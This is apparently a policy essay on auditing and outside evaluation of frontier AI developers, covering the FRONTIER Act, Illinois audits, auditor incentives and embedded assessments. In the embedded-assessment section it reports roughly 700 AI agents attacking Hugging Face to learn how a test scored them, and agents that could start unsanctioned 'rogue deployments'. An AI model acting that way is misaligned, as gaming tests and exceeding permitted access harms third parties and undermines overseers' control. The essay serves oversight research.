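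If the auditor finds a deviation, it must recommend improvements, but only to the policies and processes that ensure compliance. For example, it could tell the first company to keep a better checklist. It is free to criticize the second company's quiz, but the act does not require it to, and the company chooses the auditor. The White House Accord has the same weakness, because its auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended".

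Compliance audits still have some value for test quality. A signed report on what a company did makes its written promises more reliable, so critics can focus on whether those promises are adequate.

### The FRONTIER Act adds a judgment of adequacy

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

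| Tier | Size, measured over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it trains a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework that meets federal minimums, and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

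The federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, which closes a gap in the state laws. A company with $490 million in yearly revenue that spends $3 billion on AI development would not need an audit in Illinois, but it would count as large under the federal bill.

The compliance audit in the second tier borrows much of its wording from Illinois. The bigger change is in the third tier, where each company must hire an independent verification organization. This is a private body licensed by the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department. The verifier assesses whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could tell the company with the quiz that its test reveals almost nothing about hacking ability and recommend a better one.

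The verifier must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This keeps the developer from negotiating over a finished report before officials see it, although the developer could still argue with the verifier during the assessment. The developer then has 14 days to say which corrections it will make, and the verifier has seven days to say whether they are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the verifier's opinion on the corrections to the government and publish the report with any permitted redactions.

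If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

For less urgent problems, the developer could be fined for hiding information or failing to reply, but the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when a correction becomes compulsory, and much of the verifier's power depends on those unwritten rules.

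### How a verifier would decide what is acceptable

The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $20 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes, but if it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. No existing evaluation can be used to distinguish between these two probabilities with any confidence.

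The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in a critique of a different proposal, that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even hacking and weapons-related abilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) predicts that outside assessment will reduce conflicts of interest, but says that evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to are still very hard to build.

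Because evaluation methods are immature, a verifier's criticism is easier to trust than its approval. A verifier can see that a developer ran a hacking test with too few tokens, or never tested for a danger at all, without knowing an exact probability. But to find a model acceptable, a verifier would have to weigh its benefits against its risks, and two competent verifiers could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

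### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws and child-protection rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about how the section would apply to existing laws.

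Replacing the Illinois audit would narrow the compliance audit, since the federal version covers only the developer's framework, while the Illinois audit also covers its public summaries and redactions. The federal bill partly makes up for this by requiring developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redact, but for second-tier companies, nobody outside the government would routinely check those copies.

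On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The federal law would then override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The Illinois audit would be hard to rank because it covers more documents than the federal audit but does not judge adequacy.

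Industry and state lawmakers disagree about whether uniform national rules are worth the loss of state powers. At a panel on December 1, the head of a technology trade group said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no three-year limit, so he may have been describing a later draft or another bill.

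As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill's July 23 referral to two House committees as the last action. By late November its sponsors were rewriting it and had not released the new text. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January, it must start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities improve the prospects of Trahan's version over the original clause, but they do not guarantee that any version will pass.

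### California's earlier designs

California's legislature has considered several ways to use outside auditors. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before the bill passed.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have rewarded developers for accepting outside checks. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. If that defense is worth $50 million to a developer, it will gladly pay $5 million for a demanding assessment, but it will be just as willing to pay for an easy one that gives the same defense. A person injured by the model could also end up without compensation.

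AB 1405, another 2025 bill, would have required AI auditors to enroll in a state register and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps buyers avoid auditors with bad records, but it does less to prevent leniency, because a client who receives a lenient report has no reason to complain.

The federal bill takes the idea of licensed verifiers from these proposals but gives the legal protection to the verifier instead of the developer. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may attract organizations that could not survive one large lawsuit. It also removes a reason to be careful, so keeping verifiers honest would depend mostly on licensing.

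### When the audited company pays

Under both Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. SB 315 bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent open bribery, but an auditor who reports unfavorable findings may still lose the contract the next year.

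Credit ratings show how outside review can fail when the companies being reviewed pay for it. From the 1970s, rating agencies earned most of their money from the companies whose bonds they rated. Banks that packaged home loans into securities could approach several agencies and use the most favorable ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to examine the 2008 crisis, found that the agency Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it gave that rating in 2006.

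Leniency does not explain all of those errors, because the agencies also relied on poor models and on data from years of rising house prices. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to new securities, but the final law ordered a study instead.

### The Gujarat experiment

Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test another arrangement, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 with the old one.

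The new system changed the auditors' incentives. It assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting the plants choose them, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system to check how honest its audits were. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeated measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers to make plants appear compliant.

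Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at plants that had polluted most. The regulator already had the power to punish plants, but honest reports made that power more useful because plants could no longer count on an auditor to hide a violation. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

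Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve much less without the repeated measurements, for example. The American laws adopt only some of these features:

| Feature | Gujarat's new system | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | The developer, from a licensed group |
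| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written |
| Repeat checks | Random sample | None required | When the Under Secretary orders one |
| Reward or penalty for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | None | A bad verifier can lose its license |

AI audits are harder to repeat than pollution measurements. Technical staff can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. An outsider could also rerun a hacking test with the same model, tasks and token limit, and compare the scores. But no single measurement can show whether a company's governance is adequate, so a different conclusion from a second verifier would not prove that the first had been dishonest.

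Random assignment is also more difficult with few developers. A verifier may need months to understand a company's systems, and replacing it every year would waste much of that effort. A regulator could instead assign a new verifier every three years. The verifier would still have no reason to please the developer to keep the contract.

### Whether competing verifiers would become better or more lenient

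Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than a law that fixes one testing method. Verifiers could build their reputations by finding problems that others missed, and the government could license new methods without waiting for Congress. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer credits the organization with developing the idea of such a market.

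That argument works only if developers want the best verifier. Some might, if customers, insurers or investors trusted its reports more. But a developer that only needs to satisfy the law benefits from a verifier that asks for fewer corrections, so verifiers competing for its business would have an incentive to be lenient.

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing to prevent this. An applicant for a verifier's license must submit its benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. A verifier loses its license if its methods become obsolete, if it departs seriously from its plan, or if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the last case, it can keep the license if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate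 correction that the developer failed to make.

The threat of losing a license deters leniency only if officials catch lenient verifiers often enough. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth $15 million over the life of the relationship, so its license is worth $60 million. If a lenient report raises its chance of keeping one client by 40 percentage points, that report is worth $6 million. Leniency is then profitable unless it carries more than a 10% chance of losing the license. For a verifier with only one client, whose license is worth $15 million, the threshold is 40%.

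A major disaster would expose a lenient verifier, but such disasters should be rare, and the exposure would come too late to prevent harm. The bill's power to order extra assessments is therefore important, because officials could use it to repeat part of a verifier's work before anyone was harmed. The bill allows these checks but does not require any. Rechecking a fixed share of assessments at random, as in Gujarat, would make the risk of being caught too large for verifiers to ignore.

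The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would also report every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they had enough capacity, how independent they were, and what barriers new entrants faced. The reports could show whether one lenient firm was taking most of the clients. They would not by themselves show whether the firm's assessments were wrong, and Congress would have to act on the findings.

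### Scarce auditors, minimal compliance and protected incumbents

One objection to compulsory audits is that too few people can do them. SB 315 requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Many such experts have worked for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Illinois law has no exemption for a company that looks for an outsider and cannot find one.

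The shortage is less serious for compliance audits. Much of the work is comparing promises with records, which people who have audited other industries can do with some technical help. The first audits are not due until 2028, and the White House Accord should have created some demand by then. Adequacy assessments need rarer skills. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialist work, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. But that year would start for all of them at once, so the first verifier could be badly overloaded or charge whatever it liked.

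A second objection is that companies will do the legal minimum, and an audit of compliance may encourage this. If a company has a 5% chance of failing to carry out each promise properly, and the failures are independent, making ten promises instead of one raises its chance of at least one deviation from 5% to 40%. A company that promises more is therefore far more likely to receive an embarrassing report and a fine, so its lawyers will advise it to promise less. SB 315 reduces this problem by having the auditor assess "substantial" compliance and material deviations, but it sets no minimum for what a framework must promise.

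Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. For the very large developers, a verifier would also decide whether meeting the minimum was enough. A second-tier company could still write the weakest framework the rules allowed and pass its audit every year. To prevent that, the federal minimum would have to cover the quality of tests, not just the headings in the framework.

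The third objection is that licensing protects established firms. Licensed verifiers could press for entry requirements that newcomers cannot meet. This happened to some extent with credit ratings, where official recognition helped a few agencies dominate the market for decades. The FRONTIER Act adds to this risk by requiring an adequate plan before a verifier has had a chance to prove its methods. A provisional license for a narrow task, such as testing biological safeguards, would let a small laboratory build a track record.

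Established AI developers could benefit too, since they can afford audits more easily than new rivals. The tiers keep the burden on those rivals fairly small. A startup below both thresholds would pay nothing. A $2 million compliance audit would equal 0.4% of yearly revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold, and 0.2% of three years' development spending for one just inside the federal bill's second tier.

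## Outside testers admitted by consent: government institutes and embedded evaluators

Illinois won't require its first compliance audits until 2028. Until then, outsiders usually need a US developer's permission to study its unreleased models or internal records. Because the developer can refuse, it can also set conditions, which often limit what the testers may publish.

Both sides gain from this bargain. The testers can examine a model before release, sometimes without its safeguards, and can ask its builders about strange results. The developer gets early warning of faults, and praise from an outsider is more convincing than praise from its own staff. In return, the testers must keep secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists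 and which company built it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same few outside organizations appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

### What government institutes receive and publish

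At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, and the UK set up the institute now called AISI. The institute works by agreement with each company, and has no statutory right to see a model and no power to stop a release.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

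In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on early government access to new models. An executive order directs federal agencies, so it can settle which agency asks for a model and who tests it, but it cannot force a private company to hand one over unless a statute gives the president that power. Agreements with developers therefore remain important.

The public learns more about some tests than others. AISI has published scores for named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview's scores on AISI's simulated corporate network. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them and had no duty to the company to keep the results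 confidential. When an institute tests a model by agreement with its developer, readers can't tell whether the public report leaves out results that the institute gave the developer.

Governments have also tried to agree on the basics of reporting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, Canada and the EU. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed in 2025 that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also want headline findings that nonspecialists can understand. They did not settle how much to share when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The institute reports that the network has since completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. Developers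 have no duty to grant access on terms that fit the guidance.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access to a model.

### Two assessments inside developers' offices

Outside testers usually test a model through an interface like the one customers use. They can learn whether the model is good at hacking, but not whether the developer would notice if it began hacking from inside the company's network. An embedded assessment addresses this by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

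*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. METR carried out one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, where it worked with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pilot test of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company | Investigation of how agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face |
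| Evaluators | One | Three |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days, over three visits |
| Access | Some of the internal monitoring and security systems | Staff, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged |
| Main limits | Narrow scope, with no commitment to repeat it | No chance to question the main model or inspect infrastructure data directly |
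| Control of the public report | METR wrote it, with sensitive details redacted | The evaluators wrote it, but OpenAI could redact almost any nonpublic information |

At Anthropic, METR found several weaknesses the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. At OpenAI, the evaluators concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, mainly to learn how an automated test was scoring them.

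METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI admitted its evaluators. They had planned to spend two days there. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of records. It also gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use, which they needed because the records were too long for three people to read. They warn that the AI agents they used for much of the analysis were often unreliable.

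OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the starting date as July 7. Almost all the records came from July 7 or later. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. Readers therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

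The evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the evaluators made corrections and changed the draft's emphasis and tone. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

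OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report says that the outside assessment informed its analysis, but METR and Redwood had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims. A hasty reader could assume that they had endorsed both documents.

A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for taking "full credit for having an independent investigation" while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism is fair about the redaction rights. However, OpenAI had no legal duty to invite METR, and the evaluators believe the extra records greatly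 strengthened their report.

### Four levels of publication

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication for an embedded assessment:

| Level | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
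| Summary report | Main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| Detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence and unresolved questions | More work, and more risk of revealing secrets or weaknesses |

Even a bare statement that a review took place makes it harder to hide a bad one. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews and find serious problems in four. If three of those four developers can withdraw without the public knowing, the public sees seven reports, only one of them bad. If the evaluators can announce every review, the public also knows that three reports are missing. Readers can then be skeptical about the missing reports, as Grossman's buyers are about a silent seller.

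In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in a wider exercise that allowed silent withdrawal. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could leave before approving the release of its nonpublic information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. The four companies could redact or anonymize information about themselves, but they could not veto the final report. METR calls the lack of a veto an improvement on earlier arrangements.

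The length of a report matters less if the developer can remove whatever it likes. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has published minimum conditions for embedded work. As Charnock and colleagues summarize them, evaluators should:

- keep full editorial control
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result

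The OpenAI assessment did not meet the first condition, because OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public. It came closer to meeting the third, because METR accepted no payment beyond free use of models for its experiments.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove findings for being unfavorable. The evaluator would say whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish a response stating which recommendations it would adopt, by when, and why it rejected the others. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the developer's board or a similar body.

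The case for quarterly reports is that developers change their models and monitoring so often that an older assessment may no longer apply. A quarterly schedule would also match the default for California's confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so officials there could compare what a developer told them with what an outsider found in the same quarter.

But evaluators may not have enough staff to report quarterly. Covering the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 24 reports a year, and the report on OpenAI's agents ran to 91 pages. A fixed schedule could also require publication before a developer had repaired a dangerous weakness. In that case, the evaluator could say that it had found a serious problem and give the details after an agreed repair period.

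### What Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable. Much of what an evaluator learns inside a developer could count as commercially sensitive, so the amount of redaction depends heavily on who decides what counts.

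Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessments, from August to October 2026. In November METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Amodei promised a permanent team in a developer's offices, and neither of these efforts amounts to that. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that delays or narrows them faces no penalty.

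### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Giving outside testers access does little good if companies ignore their findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to evaluations by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations.

The researchers narrowed the findings in stages:

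| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 | 1,120 |
| Unfavorable test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Results that also met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant results with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

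To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%.

A company could fix a problem and still fail this strict standard. A developer might announce a new safeguard without naming the evaluator who prompted it, replace the model before anyone published the finding, or say nothing because describing the repair would show attackers where to look. For example, the public knows from METR that Anthropic made a quick repair after METR's visit. Under the study's definition, that repair would count only if Anthropic had also documented it and credited METR.

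Companies may have quietly fixed some of the other 154 findings, so the share they acted on could be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%. The study also can't show that all 25 documented measures worked, since a company can announce a safeguard that is easy to get around.

This is still a problem because outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed a fault or ignored it, so companies get neither credit for fixing faults nor blame for ignoring them. A public list of findings and responses would remove much of this doubt with few drawbacks, and developers could withhold technical details where necessary.

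Governments rarely made up for companies' silence. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 unfavorable findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action. They conclude that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, medicine, energy, transportation and finance. Stephen Casper, the study's first-listed author, also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

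### What evaluators should keep secret

Publishing some results would help an attacker. A report that explains exactly how a tester got past a model's biological safeguards is useful to the developer, but publishing it is dangerous at least until the developer fixes the problem. A test question about making a weapon may be dangerous to publish even if the model can't answer it.

Canada's AI safety institute has proposed principles for such cases, which appear in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the Canadian department responsible for industry and science). Evaluators should start from as much openness as possible. At a minimum, they should state:

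- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model version and settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflict of interest

The principles then identify three kinds of information that evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous test materials, attack methods that could help malicious users, and questions that developers might train their models on. An evaluator can still describe how it built and checked a secret test, and may be able to publish harmless examples that resemble the real questions.

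ISED also suggests giving different audiences different levels of detail. Developers need full details of a weakness so they can repair it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public needs enough detail to understand the result and judge how far to rely on it.

These principles justify much less secrecy than the terms at OpenAI allowed. Publishing a score with its margin of error seldom helps an attacker. On a test of 100 questions, a model that answers 83 correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so readers can see that a rival's score of 87% may not be a real improvement. Knowing who did the test, how long they had, or whether the developer has fixed the problem doesn't help an attacker either. OpenAI cited intellectual property, not danger to the public, when it limited the excerpts of its agents' reasoning.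 Protecting trade secrets can be reasonable, but an evaluator should say whether a redaction protects trade secrets or the public.

Secrecy is easier to defend when its purpose is to encourage candor. Staff may speak more freely to an evaluator who won't quote them, and companies may hand over records that they would never publish. Charnock and colleagues note that an embedded evaluator's notes can also become evidence in court. They cite the litigation over a data breach at Capital One, in which a federal court made the bank produce an outside consultant's forensic report. A developer that admits evaluators may therefore create evidence against itself and face more legal risk than a rival that refuses them.

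But the same reasoning could justify keeping every unfavorable finding private, and the public would then gain little from outside evaluators' access. A better compromise is to protect the raw material, by keeping records on site and not quoting employees, while leaving the evaluator free to publish its conclusions. If some developers refused these terms, voters and legislators would at least know that voluntary access could not secure them from every developer.

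### Whether fear of losing access softens reports

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. METR relies on donations, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it can't study unreleased models without their cooperation.

METR has admitted that this affects its work. Its Frontier Risk Report says that the need for good relationships with companies led METR to offer silent withdrawal and to challenge redactions only when they were relatively important. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It similarly wrote of its visit to OpenAI that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

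METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and its reports support that to some extent. In its report on the four companies, METR concluded that their internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not ones that would be hard to stop. An evaluator that only wanted to please its hosts probably wouldn't have published that. The admissions suggest that omission is the bigger danger. Readers lose little when METR leaves out a claim it couldn't solidly defend, but they lose more when it leaves out comparisons between companies. If outsiders can't tell whose monitoring is best, a developer has less to gain from improving its own.

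A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This may be too pessimistic now that developers have pledged to host evaluators, because ending an arrangement after a critical report would look bad. But a company can replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one and still keep its pledge.

Evaluators also face pressure in the opposite direction, because the media attention that Leicht describes rewards startling results. The two pressures don't cancel out, since an evaluator could exaggerate what a model can do while saying little about how carelessly the company supervises it. Leicht suggests separating the technical work from the campaign for more testing. Specialist firms would run the tests, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the business would commission them.

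Like METR, the government institute AISI needs developers' consent, which gives it a reason to be tactful. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may have another reason. An institute can at least build expertise on downloadable models, because no company can withdraw access to them in retaliation.

Charnock and colleagues propose several ways to protect evaluators' independence. Evaluators could rotate between assessments so that they don't grow too close to a company's staff. They could also wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed, as certain senior US bank examiners must do for a year. Where rotation isn't possible, colleagues based outside the developer could review the findings. These measures would help reduce bias from friendships and hopes of a job, but they do little about the developer's power to refuse future assessments.

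In other industries, the law removes much of that power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the banking regulator keeps examiners on site at the largest banks. These inspectors and examiners keep their access even if their reports annoy the company. The EU's Code of Practice offers partial protection by forbidding developers to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. But an evaluator would struggle to prove retaliation if the developer chose someone else for its next model.

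## Grants, prizes and legal protection: paying for better tests

METR doesn't need developers' money because donors support it, but most outside researchers need someone to pay for their staff and computing time, and some also need protection from lawsuits. Governments and developers have begun to offer both through grants, prizes and legal promises. Large customers and insurers can also encourage good testing by asking for test results before they sign a contract.

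### What the grants pay for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers academics and nonprofits in any country between £50,000 and £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund. The UK government set the fund's total at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects. According to AISI's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Shortlisted applicants work on their proposals with an AISI researcher, so the projects should suit the institute's own testing.

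The payment terms favor organizations with savings. The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. Another official description, *AISI Challenge Fund*, says that AISI pays at the end of the project, once it has approved a final report. Under those terms, a small nonprofit might have to cover a year of salaries itself, and its payment would depend on the funder's approval just when it had an awkward finding to report.

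Developers have jointly paid for tests through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants from December 2025, worth over $5 million in total and chosen from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects build or run tests, including one that examines whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Most of the rest build tools for monitoring or detection.

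The shared fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that the nonprofit SecureBio wrote about troubleshooting virus experiments. Safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain the questions, and the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported scores on SecureBio's virology questions in system cards.

Better tests do not always lead to published results, however. The fund also paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but in June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* said that their publication depended on a review for information hazards. It also announced a laboratory study in which novices would attempt a multistep biological procedure, some with help from an AI model and others with only the internet. A review by a board of biosafety and national security experts would determine whether and when the findings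 were published. Such a review is safer than publishing everything and fairer than leaving the decision to the companies whose models might look dangerous.

Developers also run their own programs. In August 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, reports that grants will typically be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Every funded test must be open source. Anthropic was less clear about sharing in 2024, when it first offered to pay outsiders for evaluations. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted that the company had not explained how the rest of the industry would benefit.

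Anthropic also tells applicants to its program what makes a good test. Researchers should define what counts as a pass, involve clinicians, and check their automatic graders against human experts. They should test long conversations, because a person in distress may not mention self-harm at first. They should also penalize needless refusals, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. A funder can insist on such details more easily than a legislature can, because the funder only has to choose between proposals. Applications closed on September 21, and the announcement listed no awards as of November 20, so it is too early to judge the results.

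### The $100 million a year proposed for CAISI

Congress gave CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the center would use that money to develop voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and license independent verifiers. The center could also pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries.

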